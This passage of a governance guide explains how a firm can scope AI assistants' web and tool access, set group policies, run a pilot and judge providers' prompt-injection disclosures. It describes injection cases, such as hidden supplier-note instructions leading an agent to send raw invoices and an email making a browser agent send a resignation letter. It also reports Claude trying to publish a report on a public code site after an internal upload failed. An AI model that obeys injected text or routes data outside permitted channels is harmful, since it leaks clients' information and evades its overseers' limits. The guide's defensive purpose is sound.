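In Lockdown Mode, users can still upload files and generate images. The mode does not change memory, conversation sharing or the use of conversations for training. It also does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so a firm whose finance staff use Codex for spreadsheets needs to restrict that access separately.

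With cached browsing, ChatGPT looks for a stored copy of the page and sends no live request outside OpenAI's network. This blocks one way for data to leak, because even if a hostile page causes the model to put a client's name in a web address, the attacker's server receives nothing. However, the cached copy can still contain hostile text that could distort the answer.

Willison (2026) approves of the design because it blocks the exfiltration part of the trifecta with fixed rules rather than another AI system that an attacker could also fool. Willison also infers from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attempt to steal data. This seems fair, and a customer that leaves the mode off should include it in the risk statement.

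#### What Lockdown Mode leaves to the customer

On personal accounts and the version of ChatGPT Business that firms buy online, Lockdown Mode blocks live connections and write actions that conflict with its protections. In managed workspaces it does not automatically disable apps. An administrator has to create a Lockdown Mode role, assign people to it, and then decide which apps and actions those people keep. OpenAI ranks the choices by how easily they could leak data:

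- High risk, and not recommended: any action in an app the firm doesn't trust, and write actions in a trusted app if outsiders might see the result. Posting to a channel that includes a supplier's staff would be an example.
- Medium risk, to use with caution: reading from a trusted app, writing where only trusted people can see the result, and searching company sources that an administrator has indexed in advance.

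There is no low-risk category. Even reading from a trusted app gives an attacker data to steal, although it provides no way to send that data out. The third medium-risk option may be gone, since administrator-managed syncing of company sources is no longer available, according to OpenAI's page on admin controls.

If a firm lets an executive's email app send messages while the executive is in Lockdown Mode, data can therefore still leave through that app. The provider is accountable for keeping live requests inside its network, and the firm's head of IT is accountable for letting the email app send messages. OpenAI warns that data may still leak through enabled apps and unforeseen combinations of features.

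OpenAI generally disables new apps by default on Enterprise and enables them on Business. Administrators can also decide in advance whether to allow all new actions that an app gains, allow only read-only ones, or block them all. This setting matters because tools can change after they are approved. Pik describes a security team that found 14 connected tool servers, three of which had changed in the previous week without review. One had gained an ability that it lacked when the team approved it. For the 160 people with client files, the safest choice is to block new actions until someone has marked them.

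ChatGPT's approval settings for apps apply only to conversations. In Workspace Agents, which staff can build for repeated tasks, the builder decides which actions are available and when the agent asks permission. A firm that allows these agents should assign someone to check them, or a junior employee may set the rules for a whole team.

These protections make the assistant much less useful. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, ChatGPT loses most of what makes its agent and research features worth having. The tradeoff is probably worthwhile for the firm's 40 executives and finance staff, but probably not for the 400 general staff.

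### Do people read approval prompts?

A customer that doesn't want to remove an action can require the assistant to ask for approval before using it. Critics of this control most often quote the figure that users approve 93% of permission prompts, which Pik says they do "without reading".

The 93% comes from *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's post about its coding agent, which reports that users accept 93% of prompts. The post also describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention after too many requests, but it doesn't measure whether users read the prompts, so "without reading" is Pik's addition.

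The approval rate alone doesn't show whether people review prompts carefully. If 93 of 100 prompts concern harmless commands, a perfectly careful reviewer also approves 93%. How people respond to the dangerous ones matters more, and Anthropic has since tested this. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task without knowing what the study was measuring. Partway through, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

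Pik was therefore roughly right about behaviour but wrong about the evidence. The experiment has weaknesses too. The testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own code, and Anthropic used the result to justify a new default in its product.

People did better in a study closer to office work. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked about 60% of these seven. They saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, which may explain much of the difference from Anthropic's result.

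Yan also tested standing rules. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This group blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant did ask, they approved two thirds of the unwanted actions. Some of the group joined after random assignment had ended, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it suggests that people often choose "ask" to postpone a decision. An administrator who already knows that the assistant should never share client files by link should choose "never" for that action.

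#### Why a prompt can hide the danger

Even an attentive employee may not have the information needed to refuse an agent's request for permission. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The request looks fine because the recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary.

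The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 such decisions each. With an ordinary prompt, volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe actions. When they saw the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps, they approved 32.5%. They approved 24% with a design that combined the relevant steps into one statement, for example that the attachment contains raw invoice rows. This last improvement is uncertain because the range of plausible effects includes zero. Most of the improvement came from supplying the missing facts, which only the provider can put in a prompt.

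Better prompts also take longer to answer. The median decision took 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 33 with the joined statement. If each of the 160 client-file staff made ten decisions a day using the joined statement, they would spend a total of almost 15 hours a day on them, and might still approve a quarter of the attacks. The firm can spare this time for a few actions but not for all of them.

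Anthropic has a classifier review its coding agent's actions in the employee's place. In the experiment with testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Willison agrees that this is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but notes that the other 11% would have gone through. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, the classifier missed 17%. A classifier can reasonably replace a tired reviewer, but the firm should still remove actions nobody needs. Cowork has a similar mode, which Anthropic makes available to members unless an owner turns it off, so the firm should decide deliberately whether to allow it.

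### Approving plans and irreversible actions

If attention is scarce, the firm should use it where it does the most good, for example by having users approve a whole plan before the assistant starts. Anthropic built Plan Mode in Claude Code for this purpose. The user can read, edit and approve the intended steps, and can still interrupt later. Users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts, which suggests that they read plans more carefully. Some of those rejections must be ordinary disagreements about how to do the work, so the figure doesn't show that people would spot an attack.

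The assistant also makes its plan before it reads the hostile page. "Compare the contract with the supplier's terms and draft a summary" is a good plan, but an injected instruction may later add a step to it. Plan approval protects against this only if the software stops the assistant from leaving the plan. A design like CaMeL can do this by fixing the steps in advance.

Another option is for the assistant to ask only before irreversible actions, such as emailing a stranger, and not before actions an employee can undo, such as writing a draft. The Frontier Model Forum recommends confirmation for irreversible actions and other high-stakes steps, and warns that prompts people click through may create an "illusion of oversight". *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should show whether the user can undo the action.

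Data theft can look like ordinary reading. Opening a web page changes nothing in the firm's systems, but if the address contains a client's name, the site receives that name and the disclosure can't be undone. OpenAI's link check handles this well because it asks the user only about addresses that aren't in a public index. OpenAI rejected a simple list of trusted sites partly because frequent warnings would teach people to click through them without thinking.

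Most firms would probably do best to block actions nobody needs, let harmless ones run, and require approval for the few that are irreversible. The provider is accountable for what the approval prompt shows, and the head of IT for which actions trigger it. An employee who approves "send report.csv to the auditor" shouldn't be accountable for invoices that the prompt didn't show.

### The firm's tools before and after scoping

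Suppose the firm's assistant arrives with ten actions, all switched on for all 600 people. Its administrators can block single actions and choose between cached and live pages. The head of IT marks each action and settles on this:

| Action | Marks | General staff (400) | Client-file staff (160) | Executives and finance (40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search cached pages | Untrusted; outward to the search vendor only | On | Research session | Off until tested |
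| Fetch live pages | Untrusted, outward | Approved sites | Research session | Off |
| Show images from the web | Untrusted, outward | Off | Research session | Off |
| Read internal documents | Private, untrusted | On | File session | On |
| Edit or delete documents | Outward if outsiders share the folder | Off | Off | Off |
| Share documents by link | Outward | Off | Off | Off |
| Read email | Private, untrusted | On | File session | On |
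| Draft email | None | On | File session | On |
| Send email | Outward | Off | Off | Off |
| Send calendar invitations | Outward | Off | Off | Off |

Before scoping, everyone had the complete trifecta in several ways. After scoping, the executives and finance staff have no outward action. The general staff still have a narrow one, because a live request to an approved site reaches the site's owner. The head of IT accepts this because general staff can't open client files.

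The 160 staff who work with client files use two sessions. The research session can read the whole web but has no access to the firm's files or email. The file session can read the files and email but can't send anything out. To compare a client's contract with a supplier's online terms, an employee saves the terms in the research session and opens them in the file session. A hidden instruction in the terms can still make the comparison wrong, but it can't make the assistant leak the contract, because the file session can't send it.

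This works only if the sessions are separate. Memory must be off, or a client's name from one session could appear in a search query in the other. Many products attach permissions to people instead of sessions. Anthropic's custom roles, for instance, grant web search and connectors to members, so the firm might need two separately configured assistants. If the provider can't supply them, the firm should not give this group access to live pages.

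These limits make the assistant less useful. Suppose each of the 160 people sends six assistant-written emails a day and takes 20 seconds to check and send each draft, or two minutes a day in total. If each also makes three web comparisons a week, and the second session adds four minutes to each comparison, together they lose 32 hours a week, nearly one full-time job. Nobody can ask the assistant to arrange a meeting with a client or tidy a shared folder. The managing director should see these losses along with the remaining risk, since a firm that finds them too great may reasonably choose differently.

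Starting with narrow permissions makes later changes easier. In Anthropic's training course, a fictional company called Pluto gives every group read-only access to its drive and wiki. Only the engineers may write to the ticket tracker, because they file tickets all day, and the owner of the risk approves this exception. According to the course, widening access later causes staff no trouble, while narrowing it breaks the routines they have built.

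### How scoping goes wrong

Unused write permissions are the easiest fault to find, and they can do harm. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found in simulations that many mainstream models choose a more powerful tool even when a weaker one would do the job. An assistant that only needs to read a folder may therefore pick a tool that can also change it. The head of IT can list the write actions that no one has used for 90 days and switch them off after warning staff.

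A single role for all 600 people is another bad sign. It usually means everyone has the permissions of the most demanding user, so a receptionist's assistant can open any client file the receptionist's account can reach.

The least obvious mistake is to allowlist sites where anyone can post. Anthropic describes a case at its own offices in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A classifier stopped it, but an egress allowlist that included the site would have let the upload through, and developers often need access to such sites. File-sharing services, forums and online forms have the same weakness, because an attacker can open an account and collect whatever the assistant sends. A trusted site may also redirect the assistant to an untrusted one.

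The head of IT should check whether a stranger could read anything the assistant sends to each domain on the list. If so, the firm should remove the domain or allow it only in sessions without private data.

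## Setting access groups and a usage policy

Tool scoping limits what the assistant can do, but the chief operating officer and the compliance manager at the firm of 600 still have to decide who gets web access and what staff may do with it. In a planning guide for regulated public agencies, Microsoft makes the usage policy and the administrator's settings entirely the customer's responsibility. It treats access management as shared, with the customer choosing the configuration and Microsoft enforcing it. This division is fair if the settings work as described, so the provider also has to supply reliable group controls, sensible defaults, logs and warning of changes.

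### Microsoft's web search policy

Administrators control Copilot's web search through a policy called "Allow web search in Copilot", which they can apply to everyone or to chosen groups. Microsoft gives them three options:

- Search is on in both Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat.
- Search is off in both.
- Search is off in Copilot's Work mode, but on in its Web mode and in Copilot Chat.

Work mode draws on the company's files and email, so the third option roughly separates private data from the web. The separation is incomplete because an employee can still upload a file to Copilot Chat, and words from the file may end up in a query.

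If the administrator allows search, employees can turn it off for themselves. In July 2026, Microsoft extended this personal switch to Copilot Chat, moved it into the advanced settings, and made the choice apply across the employee's devices. That suits someone who never wants web search, but it's awkward for someone who wants to turn it off for one confidential conversation.

Microsoft's *Recommended configuration for Copilot alignment to the ASD Blueprint*, written for sensitive organisations in Australia and New Zealand, advises staff to turn web search on for a session that needs it and off again when they start a new chat about sensitive material. Few people will open the advanced settings several times a day, so a customer shouldn't count on this as a safeguard.

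### When nobody configures the policy

If a commercial customer's administrator doesn't configure the policy, search is on unless the customer has disabled a broader policy on "optional connected experiences". Disabling that policy also restricts other features. In the Government Community Cloud, Microsoft's separate service for US public bodies, search is off by default.

Microsoft (2025) also turned web search off by default when it brought Copilot Chat to GCC High, a stricter government cloud, because sensitive government information should not leave that environment. A law firm has a similar worry about its clients' information, but as a commercial customer it gets web search turned on by default.

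A default assigns responsibility because it determines who has to act. If web search is on by default, an employee's query can reach Bing before anyone at the firm has decided to allow it. If that query reveals a client's plans, Microsoft can cite its documentation and the switch the firm didn't use, but the firm can't cite any decision of its own. If search is off by default, someone has to turn it on, and the firm can ask that person to explain the decision.

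Defaults differ between providers and even between one provider's features. Anthropic's *Enable and use web search* and Atlassian's *Manage web access for Rovo*, which covers the assistant in Atlassian's workplace software, describe opposite defaults.

| Feature | If nobody acts |
|---|---|
| Copilot web search, commercial customers | Usually on |
| Copilot web search, US Government Community Cloud | Off |
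| Claude web search, Team and Enterprise plans | Off until an owner enables it |
| Claude Cowork's built-in browser, Team and Enterprise plans | On, except in organisations that have enabled HIPAA |
| Atlassian Rovo web search | On |

In the two Claude rows, search is off by default, but Anthropic turns the browser on by default. An administrator who knows only the search setting could easily assume the browser is off too, and a browser can do more damage than search.

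The provider should be accountable for choosing a default and stating it clearly, and the customer for checking it before staff get access. The customer should also set the policy explicitly, even if it wants the default value. It will then have a record of who chose the policy and when, and a later change to the default will be less likely to affect that policy.

### Making group settings hold

Group settings can fail when someone belongs to more than one group. Suppose a finance manager's main role blocks web search, but a project team's role allows it. According to OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT*, current in December 2026, permissions add up, so the manager can search. In August, OpenAI's search page stated the opposite, that "Off" in any role blocked search. OpenAI may have changed the rule, or one page may be wrong. The firm can check which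 rule applies in ten minutes by giving a test account both roles and trying a search.

If permissions do add up across roles, a role left on "Default" can also grant search, because it inherits the workspace's setting. To keep the finance manager off the web, the administrator has to set all of that person's ordinary roles to "Off", or use a Lockdown Mode role, which overrides them.

Claude's roles also add up, beneath a switch for the whole organisation. Anthropic's *Manage custom roles on Enterprise plans* describes a "View effective role" page that lists everything a member can do and which role allows it. Every provider should offer this for web access. Claude's custom roles have two pitfalls of their own:

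- They affect only members whose account type is "Custom". An administrator could build a strict role for finance, assign it to the right group and restrict nobody, because the members still have the ordinary "User" type.
- A role set to "All capabilities" gains new features automatically, including experimental ones. A role set to "Only selected" doesn't, so it is the better choice for anyone with sensitive files.

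A correct setting may also fail in one version of a product. In reply to *Policy Allow web search in Copilot not working* (Vanderhaegen, 2025), a post on Microsoft's support forum, a support worker wrote that Work mode in the standalone app might not fully apply the policy. A month later, a customer commenting on an event page by Gilbert (2025) reported that the third option, which turns search off in Work mode, worked for Copilot in Teams but not in the new browser version, where search was on. Microsoft may have fixed both faults since then, but the two reports are still a good reason to test one account from each group in the browser, the desktop app, Teams and the phone app.

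#### Notice of changes

Providers also change what a setting controls. itelio, an IT company that republishes Microsoft's notices, reported that from August 2026 two older controls would stop restricting Copilot Chat in the mobile app. A customer that relied on those controls would have needed another way to keep Copilot Chat off phones.

In January 2026, Microsoft began enabling Anthropic's models in Copilot by default for commercial customers. In *Data access*, the Australian Signals Directorate advised government agencies to disable the models until they had formally evaluated them. A commercial customer that missed Microsoft's notice could have gained a new subprocessor without choosing to.

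Timely notice helps only if someone at the customer reads it. At the firm of 600, one IT administrator could check the notices every week and tell the chief operating officer about any change to defaults, groups or web access.

### Should web search start on or off?

Parekh recommends keeping web search on and using security groups to decide who gets it, and suggests a pilot with enthusiastic users in departments such as finance, sales and legal. Parekh argues that an assistant without current information gives outdated answers. In Microsoft's example, Copilot without web search can't name the winner of the latest Ashes cricket series. At a professional services firm, the outdated answer might concern a tax rate.

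*Copilot Web Search and Web Grounding Controls*, a community guide for US financial firms, starts from off and describes three levels of control:

| Level | Web search | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Off for everyone during initial deployment | Quarterly |
| Recommended | On for groups such as human resources, marketing and general operations; off for traders, client-facing brokers, compliance staff and executives | Quarterly |
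| Regulated | Off for everyone, with exceptions only after a risk assessment and approval by the chief information security officer | Annually |

According to the guide, a broker's query may contain a client's name or an investment idea, even if Bing never receives the sender's identity. At every level, the firm records its decision and reasons so it can explain them if a regulator asks.

The middle level is similar to Parekh's advice, since both give search to only some groups, but they differ on which groups should get it first. Parekh's pilot includes finance and legal staff, whose queries are among the most revealing in any company. The guide is right that a firm should start where a mistake would do less harm, but human resources is a strange choice for a low-risk group because its staff handle medical and disciplinary records.

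The guide also directs administrators to a web search switch in the Microsoft 365 admin center, but Microsoft says its Cloud Policy service replaced that switch and is the only place to set the policy. An administrator following the guide might wrongly conclude that search was off. The guide's own test, in which the firm signs in as a blocked user and asks a question that needs the web, would catch the mistake.

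Microsoft gives stricter advice to sensitive organisations than Parekh gives to customers in general. Its configuration guide for Australia and New Zealand recommends turning search off at first for anyone who handles sensitive material, then introducing it later with training. A professional services firm with confidential client files resembles those organisations more than it resembles a company that mostly looks up public facts.

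#### Does refusal drive staff to other tools?

The best argument for starting with search on is that employees who can't search with the approved assistant may use a personal chatbot account instead. The firm would then have no log, no contract and no control over what they paste. Microsoft's configuration guide makes a similar argument, recommending an earlier form of Copilot Chat as an alternative to less secure public AI services.

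The argument is plausible, but Microsoft offers no figures to support it and sells the alternative. Some employees will use an ordinary search engine instead. They will choose the search terms themselves, so no software will add a phrase from an open document, but the search engine may receive their network address or personal account details. Refusing access therefore moves some of the risk elsewhere. How much depends on what staff do next, which the firm can measure.

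The better plan for this firm is to start with search off, test it, and then turn it on group by group, with a published date for each decision. Staff are more likely to wait four weeks for an answer than to accept an open-ended delay. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes an intermediate mode for eligible customers that answers from OpenAI's own stored web content and can limit the use of outside search vendors. This mode would suit a group that needs public information but not the latest news.

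### What the usage policy must contain

A usage policy should be short enough for staff to remember. Microsoft's planning guide suggests deciding whether guests may use the assistant and whether staff may use it for external communications. Web access requires rules on four more subjects.

The policy should list permitted tasks in words staff use themselves. Parekh proposes sorting tasks into "allowed", "needs care" and "not allowed", and allows market summaries, comparisons of public companies and searches for public standards. "Needs care" is too vague to follow, so the firm should replace it with an instruction, such as "Ask about the company without mentioning the deal."

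The usage policy should then name the data that may not enter a web-enabled session. It should state this as a rule about employees' own actions: don't type, paste, upload or open non-public client information, health records, passwords or unannounced results while web search is available. Employees can't obey a rule like "Never send client information to a search engine" because, as the Queensland Government's *Controlling the exposure of data with M365 copilot and Microsoft copilot* (2024, since repealed) points out, users can't anticipate what Copilot's query will contain.

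Rules on checking sources should depend on what the employee will do with the answer. The WA Government (2025) expects staff in Western Australia's public agencies to review every Copilot output for accuracy and bias, but acknowledges that they may forget. Someone who gets 30 answers a day probably won't check them all. The firm could require a check before an answer goes to a client, affects a payment or is used to work out a legal deadline. The employee would open the cited page, check its date and find the supporting passage. For advice to clients, they would also find a second source on a different website.

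Finally, the policy should give one address for reporting odd behaviour by the assistant. Staff should keep the conversation and report the problem the same day, because Copilot shows them its search queries for only 24 hours. The policy should also promise not to punish employees who promptly report their own mistakes, since someone who fears punishment for pasting a client's contract into the wrong session has a reason to hide it.

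#### Which rules can a setting enforce?

Administrators can enforce some of these rules through settings. Since July 2026, for example, they have been able to exclude up to 1,000 domains from Copilot's web results, as itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains. The setting excludes no domains until someone configures it.

| Rule | Can a setting enforce it? | What still depends on staff |
|---|---|---|
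| Only approved groups may search | Yes | Not using a personal chatbot instead |
| Don't use results from listed sites | Yes, in products with domain controls | Judging sites that aren't listed |
| Don't enter card or passport numbers | Mostly, with a data loss prevention rule | Numbers in an unusual format |
| Don't enter non-public client information | Only in part, by matching names or labels | Recognising that a fact is confidential |
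| Use the assistant only for permitted tasks | Rarely | Almost everything |
| Check sources before relying on an answer | No | Everything |
| Report odd behaviour | No | Everything |

The firm should use a setting wherever one exists and save its training time for the bottom four rows. The WA Government sensibly requires training before pilot users get a licence, but its model assessment lists the limitations of training as "none". People forget training and take shortcuts, so someone also has to check a sample of real work.

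The compliance manager is accountable for whether staff can understand and follow the policy. An employee who ignores a clear rule is responsible for doing so, but the provider remains accountable for what its software adds to a query.

### The Five Eyes advice on low-risk tasks

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies from Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published joint guidance called *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The guidance recommends using agentic AI only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving it broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. It also advises organisations to introduce agentic AI in phases, extend its access gradually and reduce that access after failures.

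The guidance covers agents, which can plan and act without continuous human involvement. It distinguishes them from generative AI, which produces text or images for a person to use. A chatbot that runs one search and writes an answer is close to generative AI. An assistant that reads an inbox, searches several times and drafts replies has most of the features the agencies attribute to agents, so the advice is still relevant even if the assistant is called a chatbot.

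Separate groups with narrow permissions are a good way to follow the advice against broad access. The advice to limit assistants to non-sensitive tasks is much harder to follow, because organisations buy them to work with email, contracts and internal reports. If the firm took that advice literally, its 160 client-file staff would have little use for the assistant.

The agencies are less absolute elsewhere in the document. They call for human approval before high-impact actions, which would seldom be needed if every task were low-risk, and their conclusion recommends starting with low-risk tasks. They also wrote partly for critical infrastructure and defence, where a failure could do far more harm than a bad contract summary.

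For an ordinary firm, the lethal trifecta is a better test than the sensitivity of the data alone. An assistant that summarizes a client's contract handles sensitive data, but this use passes the test if the assistant has no web access and no way to send anything out. The agencies are right to warn about an assistant that reads client files and the open web in one session. Summarizing the contract still departs from the literal wording of their advice, so the firm should record its reasons for allowing it.

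### Web access for the firm's three groups

The firm of 600 gives everyone the assistant but starts with web search off, except for a pilot group.

| Group | At launch | If tests go well | Main rule for staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| General staff (400) | Search for 40 people, off for 360 | Search for all, with live pages from approved sites | Put only public facts in web prompts |
| Client-file staff (160) | Off | A research session without files or email | Never bring client material into the research session |
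| Executives and finance (40) | Off | Stored web content only | Don't ask about unannounced deals or results |

Each employee belongs to exactly one of these groups. The firm's identity system also contains dozens of project teams and mailing lists, so the chief operating officer forbids granting web access through any other group. New employees get no web access until their manager confirms their job, and people who change jobs within the firm lose it until their new manager does the same.

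### A pilot of 40 general staff

The pilot lasts eight weeks. IT chooses the 40 people at random from every general-staff team, because enthusiasts would probably use the assistant more carefully than their colleagues. The other 360 have the same assistant without web search, so they are a useful comparison group.

1. Before the pilot, IT sets the web search policy explicitly and tests an account from each group on every device. The 40 participants complete an hour of training before they get access.
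2. For two weeks, participants can search only cached pages. Live pages from approved sites follow in week three if nothing has gone wrong.
3. At five searches per person per day, the group produces about 1,000 queries a week. Software compares all of them with the client list, and a reviewer reads 100 chosen at random, along with the conversations around them.
4. Each week, the compliance manager takes ten answers that staff relied on and checks whether the cited pages support them.
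5. IT counts visits to public chatbots from the office network before and during the pilot, as totals for each group. If visits fall among the 40 but not among the 360, the argument about unsanctioned tools gains some support. With only 40 people, a small difference would mean little.

The firm decides in advance what each result will lead to:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| No confidential details in the 800 sampled queries or the name matches, and sources support at least 76 of the 80 checked answers | Widen to 120 people, then to all 400 a month later |
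| Sources support fewer than 76 answers | Improve the training and extend the pilot by four weeks |
| An employee typed in confidential information | Correct the guidance and extend the pilot by four weeks |
| The software added confidential words from a document or an earlier message | Turn search off where it happened until the provider explains and fixes the cause |
| Someone outside the pilot can search, or queries disappear from the log | Stop the pilot until IT finds the fault |
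| The assistant follows an instruction on a web page | Stop the pilot and send the evidence to the provider |
| The provider changes the model, search vendor or default settings | Delay any widening and repeat the tests |

If a problem can't be resolved, the WA Government's solution is to remove the users' licences. This is simple, but it takes away the whole assistant, which managers may hesitate to do over a fault in web search. The firm should be able to turn off search alone. The head of IT can do this without asking anyone, but widening access requires the chief operating officer's agreement.

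A good result would justify the next step, but the weekly sample should continue after the pilot. Even if the reviewer finds no leaks in 800 randomly chosen queries, the true rate could still be almost 0.4%, at the 95% confidence level. All 400 general staff would make about 10,000 queries a week, so as many as 37 of those could contain something confidential.

The result is also weak evidence about the other two groups. General staff can't open client files and rarely ask about acquisitions, so their queries can reveal fewer secrets. The client-file staff need a pilot of their own, and the executives and finance staff should wait until the assistant has passed the test with 50 invented prompts.

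## Disclosing and accepting the remaining risk

Suppose the pilot goes well and the firm of 600 is ready to give web search to all 400 general staff. Tool scoping, group settings and the usage policy have reduced the danger, but an instruction hidden in a web page could still get past them. The managing director has to decide whether to go ahead. Risk acceptance is a recorded decision, by someone with the authority to make it, to proceed with a stated residual risk. The managing director can accept only a risk that someone has described, and the provider has to supply much of that description.

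### Is a full solution coming?

OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre give customers little reason to wait for a fix for prompt injection.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to scams and says it is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". OpenAI's automated attacker had found an email that made the company's browser agent send a resignation letter to the user's CEO when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. A year later, OpenAI still describes injection as a challenging research problem on its help page for Lockdown Mode.

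David C, writing for the National Cyber Security Centre, says risk owners need to know that the risk will remain whatever product they buy, and should beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. Anthropic has not called the problem permanent, but Clinton wrote in July 2026 that attack success rates, though still falling, are not zero. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Ariel Fogel of the security organisation OWASP calling prompt injection an "unresolved problem". *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's head said in December that no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection.

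The best evidence for optimism comes from browser agents. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios. That result required Auto Mode, which scans incoming text for instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions. Without these protections, the attack success rate was 3.7%.

This is real progress, but for one kind of access with one set of safeguards. In Gray Swan's broader test, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, and by September Anthropic was reporting 4.8% for the same model on an updated version of the test with hundreds of new attacks. Customers will probably have to wait a long time for a success rate that stays at zero.

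### What current disclosures let a customer decide

OpenAI puts an "Elevated Risk" label on a short list of network-related features in ChatGPT, Codex and its Atlas browser. The label means that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address the feature's risks. For example, the settings screen where a developer can give Codex internet access describes what will change, what could go wrong and when the access is appropriate. This helps the developer decide whether to turn it on.

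The label helps much less with judging how large the risk is, or when it has become small. In February 2026, OpenAI wrote that it "will remove" the label once it decides that security advances have sufficiently mitigated the risks for general use. OpenAI's help page *Elevated Risk labels* is weaker, saying that OpenAI "may remove" the label once the risks are "reasonably mitigated". Neither version gives a test or threshold, and OpenAI itself makes the judgement. If a label disappears, the firm should therefore ask what evidence led to the change before it relaxes any setting. The lack of a label also doesn't show that a feature is safe.

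The help page also states that OpenAI offers labelled features on an early-access basis, outside its standard representations and warranties. Employees are unlikely to guess this from an orange warning icon, and they have no authority to accept a risk for the whole firm. An administrator should therefore decide whether to allow labelled features before staff see the switch.

OpenAI is more specific about Lockdown Mode, a setting that blocks many of the ways ChatGPT can connect to outside systems. It doesn't guarantee that the setting will prevent data theft, and says risk may remain from apps that the administrator leaves on, unforeseen combinations of features, and newly discovered techniques. It also warns that a hidden instruction in an uploaded file could still cause a wrong answer. An administrator can act on the warning about apps immediately. The other two sources of risk belong in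 the firm's risk register, which lists the risks it has identified and how it has decided to handle them.

The type of account also determines who can turn Lockdown Mode off. On personal accounts and the version of ChatGPT Business that firms buy online, users can turn it off for a single chat. In a managed workspace, an owner has to turn it off by removing the person from the Lockdown Mode role. A firm that counts on the mode in its register should therefore use a managed workspace, because otherwise an employee in a hurry can turn it off.

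Anthropic's statement that its safeguards are "not a guarantee" is honest, but it is too general to help an administrator choose any particular setting. OpenAI's document on regulated workspaces is more useful. It warns that Codex may encounter injection, malware and data theft on the open internet, and recommends restricting Codex to internal sources or listed sites, which an administrator can do the same day.

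Providers also make comparative claims, such as OpenAI's statement in its safety overview that GPT-6 Astra is "significantly more robust" to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. This may persuade a customer to choose the newer model, but the customer needs the rates in the system card to judge how much risk remains.

| Disclosure | What a customer can decide from it | What the customer still needs |
|---|---|---|
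| "Elevated Risk" label | Whether to allow a feature | A measured rate and a threshold for removing the label |
| Lockdown Mode caveats | Which apps to turn off, and what to put in the risk register | How often data still gets out |
| Anthropic's "not a guarantee" | That it needs limits of its own | Which limits, and how strict |
| OpenAI's warning about Codex | To restrict Codex to chosen sites | How much the restriction helps |
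| Published attack rates | Which kinds of access to allow, and with which safeguards | Results for its own combination of tools |

### Six elements of a useful disclosure

A customer can act on a disclosure if it covers the failure, the conditions, the measured rate, what the provider did not test, what the customer must do, and the date. Anthropic's September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 nearly meets this standard. The table shows how the six elements apply to the card's browser test.

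| Element | Why the customer needs it | Fable 5.1 in a browser |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | To judge what the harm would be | An instruction hidden in a page takes control of the agent |
| Conditions | To check that the test resembles its own use | 110 scenarios in Claude Cowork, ten attempts each |
| Measured rate | To estimate how often the failure will happen | 2.64% of attempts without safeguards, none with Auto Mode |
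| Not tested | To know where the rate stops applying | Attacks developed specifically against Fable 5.1 |
| Customer's action | To get the protection that the provider measured | Keep Auto Mode on |
| Date | To know when to ask again | September 2026, before the release of Fable 5.2 |

Anthropic doesn't set out the "not tested" and "customer's action" entries in this form, but they follow from its description of the test. Testers developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and used them on the newer ones, so an attacker who studied Fable 5.1 might succeed more often. Even for the attacks in the test, no successes in 1,100 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.27%, at the 95% confidence level and assuming independent attempts.

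The same card shows why the conditions have to include which model actually answers. When certain safety filters are triggered, Anthropic passes a request intended for Fable 5.1 to an older model. Of the 29 browser attacks that succeeded without safeguards, 21 came through these fallback models. The effect was much larger in coding, where Anthropic's figure for Fable 5 was 0.41% in June but 9.70% in September, without the filters that look for injections. The September tests were the first to include fallbacks, and Opus 4.8 handled 99% of the requests sent to Fable 5. Other differences between the tests may also have mattered, but a customer that knew only the June figure would have had a poor idea of the risk it was accepting.

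Anthropic also disclosed that Gray Swan had found a mistake in earlier results. Some tests labelled "without thinking" had let the models reason before answering. A provider should send corrections like this to its customers, because few will reread a system card that is well over 80 pages long.

The card has no separate result for plain web search, or for search combined with a company's email and documents, which the firm's general staff will use. The firm should ask the provider for that result and, if there is none, record that it is missing.

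### From a disclosure to a decision

The firm can turn the provider's disclosure into a decision in six steps.

1. The head of IT collects the provider's written disclosures for the exact product and model, and notes which of the six elements are missing.
2. The head of IT assesses one use by one group. "Web search for general staff" is narrow enough, but "the AI assistant" is not.
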